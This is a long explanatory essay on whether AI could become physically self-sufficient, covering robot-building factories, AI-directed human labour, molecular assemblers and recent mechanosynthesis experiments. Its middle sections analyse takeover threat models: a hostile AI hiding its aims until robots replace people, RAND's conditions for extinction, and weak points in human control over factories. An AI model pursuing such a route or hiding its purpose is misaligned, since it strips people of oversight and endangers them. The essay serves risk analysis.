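In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, imagines that people make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". Those robots would then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, which would build chip plants and data centres. He wrote that robots able to build other robots "aren't that far off". *Sam Altman predicts AI will soon build robots and data centres* (Dayanand, 2025) reports that he repeated the prediction at a conference in Dubai.

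Altman's essay also says that developers should first solve the alignment problem, which he defines as guaranteeing that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. Then, he says, they should make the technology cheap and widely available, without concentrating it in one person, company or country. He does not explain who would decide that the alignment problem was solved, or what would stop a company from building the robots before then.

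Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has made bolder claims. In a February 2026 post reproduced by the financial site Finviz, he called Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus the first von Neumann machine, a machine that can copy itself. He predicted that it could build a whole civilisation unaided on any suitable planet. According to Scientific American, he also told SpaceX investors that the company would build satellite factories on the Moon, staffed largely by robots. He admitted that this "sounds like super sci-fi right now". Universe Today quotes him predicting "self-growing bases on the moon".

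Tesla's Optimus robots are far from running a factory. The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled* reports that in January 2025 Musk projected 50,000 to 100,000 of the robots for 2026. A year later he acknowledged that none was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, although the company had deployed more than 1,000. Tesla has since removed references to mass production of Optimus from its quarterly presentation to shareholders.

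Figure AI describes a smaller step in *BotQ*, a page about its robot factory. Under the heading "Robots building robots", the company says humanoids will assemble key components and carry goods between workstations, so the factory doesn't need bulky conveyors. According to Heise's *Figure AI builds BotQ factory for mass production of humanoid robots*, people would do part of the production by hand and supervise the automated part. In 2026 Figure reported that the factory was making one robot an hour, but that rate doesn't show how much of the work the robots did.

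These statements are good evidence of what the companies want to do, but much weaker evidence of when they will manage it. The companies also all need investors who believe in rapid growth.

### People as the hands

AI could run a factory without robots if people followed its instructions. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to come before full automation because it requires only better AI. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch what they did and give each of them specific advice. It could use the same recordings to improve the methods of a whole factory or industry. It could also coordinate large projects by tracking everyone's work and adjusting the plan.

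Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could increase physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the increase | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and American labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour |
| Better-run firms | 3 | The top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | A guess at the effect of office workers switching to manual work |

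The three factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten, but all three are weak estimates. Wages depend on where people live and how well they can bargain, as well as on how much they produce. And $26 is twice $13 but only a third more than the middle of the range.

The best firms may owe their lead to better machines or a better product, which an AI could not give to other firms just by instructing their staff. They may also employ the best workers, in which case the first two factors partly count the same advantage twice. The third factor is right only if there are enough tools and machines for all the newcomers. If the true factors were 1.3, 1.5 and 1.5, output would rise about threefold.

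Some equipment would limit output however well an AI directed the work. A furnace that already runs day and night can't make ten times as much steel just because its operators become more skilful. An AI would help most where skilled labour is the main limit, as it often is in construction and repair. Robots are still poor at much of that work, so an AI could direct people to do it until robots improved.

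Lee thinks this would take tens of millions of people. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough if robots did most of the work, but Lee considers the remaining tasks too scattered for so few people.

A rough calculation supports Lee. It takes about five workers to keep one person on duty at a site day and night, allowing for weekends and holidays. ASML alone has 5,100 suppliers. If each had one site and needed one person on duty, they would employ 25,500 people, not counting those at mines, power stations or chip factories. Travelling crews could look after several sites each if problems were rare, and an AI might design a supply chain with fewer sites. But a few thousand people would probably be enough only after someone had rebuilt much of the industry for that purpose.

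The number of people an AI depends on matters for control because people can refuse to work. They might rebel against an AI that ran all of society, as Lee hopes, but a technician who repairs a pump for a normal wage may not care whether a person or an AI wrote the instructions. An AI that depended on tens of millions of people would be vulnerable to a general strike, but only if the workers realised what they were working for.

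### Whether AI could afford to remove people

In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' fears into two kinds: that people will use very powerful AI as a weapon, and that they will lose control of it.

A common response to the fear of losing control of AI is that AI needs people too much to kill them. *The AI apocalypse myth*, an online essay, compares the relationship between people and AI to a symbiosis. It argues that AIs would lose their electricity without people, so only a suicidal AI would try to exterminate humanity, and most other AIs would side with humanity against it.

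AI Impacts argues more carefully that an AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so killing everyone before it knew it could run its own supply chain would be reckless. An AI without long-term goals might not mind dying, but it would also have less reason to seek power. AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't rule out an AI that destroys itself along with everyone else, as some murderers kill themselves along with their victims.

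In reply to *The AI apocalypse myth*, one reader suggested that a hostile AI would wait to kill people until it could do without them. It would first persuade them to build capable robots, then use the robots to maintain itself, generate its power and make more robots. Another reader pointed out that Uber depended on human drivers while it was trying to develop driverless cars.

The essay accepts that AIs would eventually stop needing people, but expects this to take much longer than advances in software. It expresses the hope that by then AIs would be intelligent enough to feel compassion for people. This is a large concession, because the AIs' dependence would protect people only for a time, and after that people's safety would rest on the AIs' goodwill.

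Waiting would carry risks for the AI too, since people would have years to notice and intervene. AI Impacts argues that practice at running a supply chain would be easier to spot than a hidden motive. The AI would also need help from specialists in many countries, who would be harder to win over than a small group it could choose. Cotra suggests asking how a hostile AI would ultimately become self-sufficient, because even an attempt in the near future would probably involve steps toward self-sufficiency that people could watch for.

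This works best against an AI that has to prepare in secret. If a company uses an AI to run its chip factory, the AI gets the same practice openly, and the company will probably advertise its success to investors. People could watch every step towards self-sufficiency and see each one only as good business. The years of waiting would therefore help only if people kept the ability to shut the system down, even when giving up that ability would make the factory more profitable.

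### What it would take to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, but not whether it would try.

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that detonating all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are so numerous and widespread. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Vermeer's team could not rule out extinction through disease, or through manufactured gases that heat the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide. But it concluded that none of these things could happen by accident, and that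 each would be immensely difficult to do on purpose.

The team concluded that an AI could not cause human extinction unless it met four conditions. It would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose for long enough to succeed, and be able to carry on without people. In the disease scenario, the AI would have to hunt down isolated survivors after most of the people who maintained its equipment were dead. By then, according to the team's report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down".

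In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND chose the wrong test, because conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that had taken control could exterminate people later, by any method and at any pace. If it lacked robots for some task, it could steal money and hire people.

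A country may surrender long before most of its people are dead, as the Netherlands did after the bombing of Rotterdam. But a German army had already invaded, and the Dutch surrendered because they expected more bombing, so the death toll understates the force involved. An AI would need to pose a comparable threat, perhaps with an automated military or with people who fought on its side. The German occupiers kept using Dutch workers and officials, and an AI that still depended on people would likewise have a reason to keep them alive, though not to leave them free.

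One reader replied that RAND deliberately limited its question to extinction, so evidence that AI could take control more easily doesn't refute its answer. But people could lose control to AI long before it was able to kill everyone, even if RAND is right about how hard that would be.

### Where people still have to say yes

Today a company needs many people's permission to build and run a factory. They can refuse at several points, but each kind of control has gaps:

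| What the factory needs | Who can refuse | Where the control is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Landowners, planning and environmental authorities | An existing factory can often change its managers without new permission |
| Electricity | The grid operator or power company | A site with its own power station may not need a connection |
| Money | Banks and investors | A profitable company can pay for its own expansion |
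| Imported machines | Customs and export-licensing authorities | They have less power over parts made in the same country |
| A legal owner | Shareholders, directors and courts | Directors may approve whatever the AI recommends |

Ownership is the most general of these controls. AI systems generally can't own land or sign contracts in their own name, so a person, company or public body must do it for them. An AI trying to get a factory for itself would have to deceive the owners or win them over, and any official, banker or supplier who dealt with the owners might notice something odd. But if the owners willingly let the AI run the business, their signatures would be genuine and outsiders would have less reason to be suspicious.

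These controls also exist for other purposes. A planning authority considers traffic and pollution, a bank assesses whether the company can repay its loan, and customs officers check tariffs and licences. None of them normally has to check whether a factory could keep running without people, or whether its owners could still shut it down. Governments could add those questions to the approval process, although a country that did so alone would face the competition Binder describes.

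Permits might not slow an automated industry much. If approval took two years and the industry doubled every year, companies would have to apply for four times as much capacity as they needed when they applied. Planning that far ahead would be a nuisance, but it would cost much less than leaving machines idle. The authorities would struggle more, because the number of applications would also double every year. If they used AI to keep up, AI systems would be both preparing the applications and deciding on them.

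In 2026 workers can still stop any large factory without an official decision. TSMC's fabs need tens of thousands of staff, and Figure's plans for its robot factory include human supervisors. If the technicians left, production would stop, even if the owners or their AI tried to continue it. Automation removes this control by design, since a factory that needs no workers can keep running during a strike. A court could still order the factory to close, but if the police and army were also automated, AI systems would have to carry out the order.

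## Molecular assemblers as proposed

People keep much of their power over an automated industry because it depends on thousands of suppliers, any of which could refuse to cooperate. Machines that built things out of atoms or small molecules might need hardly any suppliers. If one kind of machine could make every part of a product and of itself, the supply chain would shrink to feedstock, energy and instructions.

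A lunar factory would import its chips because the equipment for making them is so much heavier than the chips. Freitas and Merkle argue that molecular machines would not have this problem. Their example is a robot arm designed on paper by K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who proposed molecular manufacturing. The arm has about 4 million atoms in some 50 parts, so it weighs only about 50 times as much as an average part. If it placed a million atoms a second, it could make parts equal to its own weight in about four seconds. But these figures leave out the arm's base, controls and power supply, so a complete machine would take longer.

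### An arm, a tape and a supply of molecules

In 1981 Drexler argued that learning to design proteins would open a path to machinery that could position reactive groups of atoms precisely. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which Freitas and Merkle quote at length, called such a machine an *assembler*. It looks like a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads a tape of bumpy polymer molecules and turns the bumps into arm movements and tool changes. Conveyors bring in molecules, some to power the motors and others to build with.

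An assembler alone cannot copy itself. Drexler's *replicator* adds more arms to hold the work, equipment to process chemicals and probably a simple computer. As in von Neumann's design, a tape holds the instructions, and each new machine gets its own copy.

In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), Drexler developed methods for designing moving parts a few billionths of a metre across. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) proposed machines made of *diamondoid* materials, meaning diamond and similarly stiff solids, and included chapters on positional uncertainty, errors and energy loss.

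Freitas and Merkle later started the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of researchers, to develop the idea. According to the group's *What is a Nanofactory?*, most diamondoid machinery would need 12 elements, of which carbon is the most versatile. NASA's lunar factory would have needed 18 elements.

### Placing a few atoms

In mechanosynthesis, an arm holds the reactive atoms away from everything except the one place where they should bond. Chemists ordinarily let molecules collide at random and choose the conditions so that most reactions give the product they want.

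The assembler first loads its tool. In one design that Freitas and Merkle describe, a chamber in the assembler's wall captures a molecule of acetylene, a gas made of carbon and hydrogen, by bonding to it. Other machinery carries the molecule inside and prepares it for use. The arm then receives a tool tip carrying a few atoms ready to react, and moves it towards the unfinished product. All this happens in a near-perfect vacuum, or perhaps an inert fluid, so that the tip has nothing else to react with.

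The arm must now hold the tip steady, although everything at room temperature vibrates. If the arm behaves like a spring of stiffness *s*, the typical distance by which heat moves its tip in any one direction is

σ = √(kT / s)

Here kT is the thermal energy, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the tip strays by about 0.02 billionths of a metre. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are about 0.15 billionths of a metre apart, so the tip would nearly always stay close to its target. An arm a hundred times less stiff would stray ten times as far and could easily hit the wrong atom. Drexler therefore designed his arms to be short and thick, and preferred diamond to the more flexible molecules found in living things.

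When the arm presses the tip against the workpiece, the atoms on the tip bond to the workpiece. This bond must be stronger than their bond to the tip, or they will come away when the arm withdraws. Clamps then release the used tip, which travels down a tube inside the arm to be recharged while a fresh one comes up. The arm moves along by a few atoms and starts again. It does this about a million times a second, according to Drexler's description, which Freitas and Merkle also quote.

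Drexler thought this would make manufacturing more exact. In an ordinary factory, small errors in the sizes of parts can add up until the machine doesn't fit together. Atoms in a stiff solid are either bonded or not, so small errors cannot add up. A bond could still form in the wrong place, however, and some chemists, most prominently Richard Smalley, have denied that a tool could control reactions in this way at all.

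### Sixty-nine billion machines in ten hours

In 1986 Drexler estimated that a replicator would need fewer than 150 million atoms, about 100 million of them in its computer. He rounded this up to a billion to leave a margin for error. Working at a million atoms a second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as fast as a bacterium in good conditions.

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds. A single machine working alone would make 36 copies in that time. If every copy also made copies, the population would double 36 times:

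2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

That many machines would weigh about 1.4 milligrams if they were mostly carbon. Their total weight would reach a tonne after 66 doublings, or a little over 18 hours, which agrees with Drexler's statement that this would take less than a day.

The figure of 1,000 seconds depends on how many movements the arm needs to place an atom. If a machine has *N* atoms, and its arm takes *m* steps per atom and *r* steps a second, the copying time is

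τ = N × m / r

Drexler in effect assumed one step per atom. Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, considered a very simple replicator with 10 million atoms, a hundredth of Drexler's total. It would need about 10,000 small steps to place each atom, including changes of tool. At a million steps a second, it would take 28 hours to copy itself and would still be making its first copy when Drexler's population reached 69 billion. But its population would also grow exponentially, and would reach 69 billion after 36 doublings, which would take six weeks.

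### What the machines would run out of

Drexler's replicators float in a bath of suitable chemicals and stop multiplying when the chemicals run out. A kilogram of feedstock would last his billion-atom machines about 15 and a half hours, and a million times as much would last only five and a half hours longer. Outside the bath, the machines would have to find their own materials and energy, as living things do.

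After the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in 2000 about self-replicating technology, Robert Freitas analysed the danger known as "grey goo", a mass of tiny machines that turns the living world into more of itself. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimated that the simplest such machine would have about 70 million atoms and could perhaps copy itself in 100 seconds. With unlimited energy and no obstacles, its descendants could use up the carbon in all living matter in about two hours.

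Self-replicating machines released at a single site and carried by wind at ten metres a second would take about a month to spread around the world. Someone who scattered them evenly over a million sites could cut that to 40 minutes, so distance alone would offer little protection.

Scarce elements could slow the copying further. Some diamondoid designs are 8 per cent sulphur by weight, but living matter contains only about 0.2 per cent. A machine that had to collect its sulphur from living matter could take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, although a designer might find a recipe that needs less. The machines could not live on ordinary rock, because it contains very little usable energy. Freitas thought the greatest near-term danger might be machines that consume simpler materials, such as tyres and asphalt, which are uniform, rich in energy and found along roads everywhere.

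Errors would also reduce growth. Suppose that one misplaced atom ruins a copy. If the chance of a mistake is ε for each atom, the chance of a sound copy is about

p = e^(−Nε)

With Drexler's error rate of one in a trillion, 99.9 per cent of copies of a billion-atom machine would work. At one error in a billion, only 37 per cent would work, and ten hours would produce about 79,000 machines instead of the 69 billion that perfect copying would produce. At one in 100 million, only one copy in 22,000 would work, and a machine would need about eight months to make a working copy. It would probably break down first, and a population shrinks if its machines average fewer than one working copy each before they fail.

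Smaller machines can tolerate a higher error rate. Freitas and Merkle describe a "minimal" assembler from *Nanosystems* with about 20 million atoms, designed for an error rate of one in 100 million. By the same formula, 82 per cent of its copies would be sound. Drexler expected mature systems to make one error in 10¹⁵ operations, a rate ten million times lower. But in a 2006 review quoted by the Nanofactory Collaboration, the US National Research Council said the error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems were difficult to predict reliably. It had found no experimental results to support a prediction.

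### The heat limit

Freitas found a stricter limit in the heat that the machines would give off, using Drexler's figure of about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they built. Freitas and Merkle later calculated a theoretical minimum for their own assembler of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per carbon atom, or 56 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, which is of the same order of magnitude as Drexler's figure.

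The Earth gets rid of extra heat by radiating it into space, and it can radiate more only if it becomes warmer. If the machines must process a mass *M*, give off heat *E* per kilogram, and can release no more than *P* watts without overheating the planet, the time they need is at least

T = M × E / P

In Freitas's simplified model, a surface 4°C warmer than normal can radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more, roughly a thousand times the power people were using when he wrote. All living matter weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. At that power, consuming it at 100 megajoules per kilogram would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

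Faster machines would make the planet hotter. Freitas estimated that if they raised its average surface temperature to 27°C, the heat-limited stage would take about seven months. Machines that copied themselves in 100 seconds would reach the heat limit when they weighed 50 million tonnes in total, or 0.001 per cent of the mass of living matter. Without that limit, they could complete the 17 remaining doublings in half an hour, but heat would make each doubling take about twice as long as the one before.

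These times are probably too long. Freitas assumed an energy use of 100 megajoules per kilogram of living matter, but Drexler's figure was per kilogram of finished machine. Living matter is only 23 per cent carbon, so by Freitas's own estimate the machines made from it would weigh at most 23 per cent as much. Correcting for this gives four and a half months at 4°C of warming and less than a month at 27°C. But Freitas noted that the real Earth radiates heat less well than his model, which would add about 40 per cent to the times. Disposing of the leftover matter would also produce heat. Even the corrected times are far longer than two hours, but they leave much less time for a response.

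The limit also assumes that the machines are inefficient. Drexler thought that nearly reversible processes might release only 0.1 megajoules of heat per kilogram, a thousandth as much. Freitas calculated that the last doubling could then take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling the water the machines needed. But he knew of no design that efficient, and he thought early machines were unlikely to do much better than enzymes, which evolution has been improving for billions of years. Running the arms faster would produce more heat, which would cause more mistakes. For one type of tiny force sensor, the chance of a false reading rises from 0.2 per cent at 27°C to 3 per cent at 227°C.

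Freitas concluded that satellites could detect the heat early enough for people to respond. Machines that grew slowly to avoid detection might have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of living matter each year just to outpace plant regrowth. But detection is useful only if people can then destroy the machines. The defences Freitas proposed would themselves use advanced nanotechnology, which people would need to have ready beforehand.

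### Machines that live on air and sunlight

Heat gives less protection against another of Freitas's examples. He imagined solar-powered airborne machines made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen taken from the air. He thought such machines would be very difficult to build. Each would also need thick graphite armour to stop ultraviolet light from breaking its chemical bonds. For a working core 118 billionths of a metre across, the armour would make the whole machine about 100 times as heavy.

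These machines would copy themselves in about 46 minutes. If spreading took no time, one machine and its copies could block most of the world's sunlight in two days. Existing instruments could detect the dimming once it reached 1 per cent, but only three and a half hours would then remain before full coverage.

Their growth would then stop being exponential because they would shade one another. Additional machines would capture no more sunlight in total, so the population would produce the same mass of new machines each hour, like a factory with a fixed supply of parts. Freitas calculated that it would take another 72 days to use up the carbon in the atmosphere. The plants and people underneath would start to be harmed long before then.

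### From floating replicators to a desktop factory

Machines that forage in the wild are hard to design because each has to find and process its own raw materials, protect itself, carry its instructions and do every step of its own construction. *Nanosystems* instead proposed a division of labour in which molecular machines stay fixed in place and pass parts to larger machines. Others later called this design a nanofactory.

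A single fixed arm would also be too slow to make anything large. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* calculates that an arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a gram of product. Drexler's system would therefore use vast numbers of arms and other devices in parallel. It starts with a solution of small organic molecules. Sorting devices pick out the right molecules and turn them to face the right way. Mills, which work like tiny assembly lines, use them to make blocks up to about a millionth of a metre across. Robot arms join these into bigger blocks, and larger, slower arms join those.

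After ten stages, which take about an hour in total, the factory delivers a product that weighs about a kilogram and measures about 20 centimetres across. Relatively few stages are enough because the number of molecules in each piece grows quickly with each stage. Drexler wrote that if every piece consisted of 1,000 smaller ones, only ten levels would separate a car from molecules.

Hall explained why such a factory could grow faster than a population of identical replicators. A replicator with two general-purpose arms works twice as fast as a replicator with one, but it also has about twice as much to build, so the copying time stays the same. A device that makes only one part can be simpler and faster than a general-purpose arm. He estimated that a system of about 100 specialised mills could in principle reproduce itself in two milliseconds, although he deliberately chose an extreme case.

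One simple arm would need more than 600 years to build that system atom by atom. If it first made copies of itself for 17 generations, there would be 131,072 arms, which could finish the job together in another 42 hours. The whole process would take three weeks. A series of gradually improving designs could cut this to a week and a half, but only if all the designs were ready. Hall noted that at that speed, the engineering would take longer than the construction.

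### Safe, but still exponential

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. According to Drexler (2004) in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, its message was that manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient without self-replicating systems. He complained that fear of runaway machines had held back serious discussion of nanotechnology. He and Phoenix claimed that nobody needed to build such machines to make useful products, not that the machines were physically impossible.

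Their argument removes the main reason an engineer might choose to build a foraging replicator. Freitas had already concluded that such a machine was very unlikely to arise by accident, because making one that could eat everything would take a long and deliberate effort. Neither point rules out someone building one as a weapon.

Molecular machines could still multiply under this argument. No arm or mill in a nanofactory can copy itself, but the whole factory might, just as Butler's steam engines reproduced through many separate workshops. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* concludes that its factory should be able to make duplicates of itself as well as larger versions. Hall likewise counts a system as self-replicating if it makes every kind of machine it contains, even when materials, energy and control come from outside. A kilogram nanofactory takes an hour to make a kilogram of product,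 so one that can make all its own parts could double every hour.

Unlike free-floating assemblers, a nanofactory has to be connected to its supplies. A new copy does nothing until someone or something attaches it to gas, electricity and cooling. Freitas (2006) imagined household nanofactories with feedstock piped in like today's natural gas. A nanofactory is much easier to stop than a cloud of floating machines, because whoever controls the pipes and cables can cut off its supplies.

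Those supplies would quickly limit growth. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, a factory that made a kilogram an hour would give off 28 kilowatts of heat, as much as ten or more electric kettles. After 20 hourly doublings, about a million nanofactories would give off 29 gigawatts, equal to the electrical output of about 29 large nuclear reactors, and need more than 1,000 tonnes of feedstock an hour. The factories could not keep doubling every hour unless somebody built power stations and pipelines at the same pace.

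To survive without people, nanofactories would have to provide for themselves everything that comes from outside:

| What a nanofactory needs | Who could supply it at first | What it would have to build instead |
|---|---|---|
| Acetylene, propane or natural gas | Gas and chemical companies | Equipment to get carbon and hydrogen from air, water or plants |
| Small amounts of other elements | Mines and chemical companies | Equipment to extract and purify them |
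| Electricity | The grid | Solar collectors or generators |
| Cooling | Water or air, with pumps | Pumps, pipes and radiators |
| Designs and instructions | Engineers, or an AI in a data centre | Computers able to run that AI |
| Installation and repair | Technicians | Robots |

In the design that takes in acetylene, products made only of carbon and hydrogen need no other elements, but each copy of the assembler needs 30 atoms each of silicon and tin for its tool tips. Like the lunar factory's imported parts, these atoms must be supplied separately. They would be easy to supply, since a gram of tin contains enough atoms for more than 10²⁰ assemblers, but without any tin the copying would stop.

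### Copying itself is not enough

A replicator need only make more replicators. Freitas pointed out that one designed only to copy itself could be simpler and faster than a general-purpose manufacturing system. Bacteria also mostly make more of themselves, and they could not keep a data centre running, however many there were. In von Neumann's terms, such a replicator has no useful extra machine *D*.

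Replicators that ate the living world or blocked the sunlight might be terrible weapons, but they would not make AI self-sufficient. For that, AI would need a system that could also make computers and their power supply. If an AI released machines that ate the living world, they could kill the people who ran its power stations without replacing them. Machines that blocked the sunlight would also cut off its solar panels.

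Supporters of nanofactories expect them to make a much wider range of products. The Nanofactory Collaboration lists computers, medical robots and devices for cheap energy as possible products. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, gives the example of a laptop with a billion processors. If a nanofactory could make all of these, it could replace the chip factories, mines and machine shops that make today's supply chain so long. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* quotes Drexler's own warning that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". However, they would only need to make what the AI and its industry required.

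These expectations all depend on mechanosynthesis. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* argues that present-day engineering could solve the remaining problems of its design, except those in the machines that do the chemistry. Those machines carry out the whole cycle of loading, positioning, bonding and recharging, without which the rest of the factory has no parts to assemble.

A replicator that can make computers may still be too small to hold a large AI model. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Even at one atom per bit, storing it would take 8,000 times as many atoms as there are in Drexler's billion-atom machine, and about 80 times as many as in a typical bacterium. Running AI inside bacteria-like machines, as Cotra speculates, would therefore require much smaller models, or many machines sharing one. A nanofactory avoids this problem because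 it can build a separate computer of any size.

Replicators could also receive their instructions from such a computer. Ralph Merkle proposed this "broadcast architecture", in which a central transmitter sends instructions to simple machines that don't store the full set themselves. Freitas called it inherently safe, since the machines stop when the transmitter does. But that protects people only if they control the transmitter. If an AI sends the instructions and the replicators can maintain its computer, the AI can keep them multiplying.

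Having to make things other than nanofactories would also slow growth. A one-kilogram nanofactory that used 28 kilowatts, all from sunlight, would need about 700 square metres of solar collectors averaging 40 watts per square metre over day and night. Even as films weighing only 100 grams per square metre, the collectors would weigh 70 kilograms, so the factory would take about three days to make a copy of itself and the collectors to run it. Making computers, robots and equipment for gathering feedstock would take longer still.

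## What laboratories can build at the molecular scale

Nanofactories and free-floating assemblers both depend on mechanosynthesis, but for decades the argument that it could build complicated things relied mainly on calculations. Between December 2025 and June 2026, researchers at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported using mechanosynthesis to remove single atoms from a silicon surface and to attach carbon at chosen places. Their experiments help settle part of a dispute that began in the 1990s.

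### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, an American chemist, shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a football-shaped molecule of carbon. In an interview a year later for Pescovitz's *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, he described two problems with building atom by atom. A robot's fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to work among other atoms. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off in the right place.

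Smalley thought one finger could not add an atom by itself, because the reaction also involves 10 or 20 atoms nearby. Each can move in three directions, so there are up to 60 motions to control. Freitas and Merkle summarise his objection as saying that a region one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across has no room for all the fingers needed. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Smalley asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive and answered "never".

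Two years later the two men exchanged letters, published in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler said none of his designs had such fingers. The arm would hold a molecule with a reactive end, and the other atoms would stay in place because they were bonded to their neighbours. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would change the position, the reacting molecules or the target.

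That answers the point about fat fingers, but Smalley had a better objection. He had told Pescovitz that a finger tipped with a catalyst or an enzyme could probably do the chemistry. In 2003 he argued that this would not give Drexler what he wanted, because enzymes work only in water, and living things cannot make steel, copper or crystals of silicon. Drexler replied that a nanofactory would use machinery instead of enzymes to bring the molecules together. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

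Neither man settled the dispute. Drexler relied on theoretical analysis and could not point to a set of reactions that anyone had carried out with such a tool. Smalley showed that enzymes did not offer a ready-made solution, but he did not show that a dry tool had to fail. He also overstated the need for water, since chemists had been running some enzymes in organic solvents since the 1980s. Only an experiment could show whether a tool in a vacuum would carry out the intended reaction repeatedly.

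### A microscope with the roles reversed

A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip across a surface without touching it. A voltage makes electrons cross the gap, and the current falls steeply as the gap widens. The instrument raises and lowers the tip to keep the current constant, and records these movements to map the surface atom by atom. Researchers have also used such tips to move atoms since 1990, when two physicists at IBM arranged xenon atoms on nickel.

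A metal tip is a poor chemical tool because its user seldom knows exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged, and contact with the surface can rearrange them. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids this problem by reversing the roles of tip and surface. The moving probe is a silicon chip with a pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall. Heating the chip at 1,200°C for five minutes blunts the pyramid and leaves a clean, flat terrace of silicon atoms on top, tens of nanometres across. This terrace is the workpiece, and the tools are molecules standing on a second piece of silicon that faces it.

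Each tool has a rigid cage of atoms, three legs that bond to the silicon, and a head that points away from it. The head is a pair of carbon atoms capped by a protective iodine atom. Because the molecule is taller than its surroundings, current flows through it as the chip passes over, and the instrument records a picture of the terrace. The same molecule can both image the workpiece and react with it.

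Chemists make these molecules in bulk, so every intact one has the same structure. Hundreds can stand on a tiny area of silicon, and the researchers can react one with the terrace, then move to a fresh one to image the result. Some molecules land in the wrong position, but these are easy to avoid because they give a poor picture or none.

In the first experiment, hydrogen covered the terrace. The researchers used a voltage to knock the iodine off a tool, which left a carbon atom that bonds readily with hydrogen. They lined it up with one hydrogen atom, set the voltage to zero and moved the two surfaces 200 picometres (trillionths of a metre) closer, then 50 more on each new attempt. In the case they detail, the hydrogen atom transferred to the tool at 350 picometres. With no voltage, there was no current to break the bond, so the movement must have caused the reaction.

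The tool removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials, but in seven of those the atom came from the wrong site. In the remaining trial, the tool apparently broke and its next approach went too deep, stripping hydrogen from a wider area. When the team removed a second atom to make a pair of bare sites, each of the 24 attempts removed one atom, and 21 gave the intended pair. At those rates, about five in eight attempts at a complete pair would succeed at both steps.

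### Adding carbon

Construction requires adding atoms as well as removing them. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same tools to add carbon. They used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on either side of a groove in the terrace. Then they uncapped a tool, centred it on the gap and brought it closer in steps of 50 picometres, taking a picture after each step.

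When the tool gets close enough, its outer carbon atom bonds to the silicon. The carbon pair is now attached to the terrace at one end and to a germanium atom in the tool's cage at the other. As the surfaces move apart, one of these bonds has to break. If the germanium bond breaks, the pair stays on the terrace, tips over and bonds to the second bare site. The researchers can then repeat the procedure with a new tool above the pair, adding a second pair to make a chain of four carbon atoms.

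They reported the results of 351 such operations, all at 4 kelvin, or −269°C:

| Operation | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Lengthen one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthen the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

The four operations, done in order, would all succeed about 70 per cent of the time. The largest pattern was an X made of nine carbon pairs. The structures stayed intact for days or weeks at this temperature.

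These yields depend on how the surface is prepared. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon, with no hydrogen to protect the neighbouring sites. The tool deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 trials. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the terrace instead.

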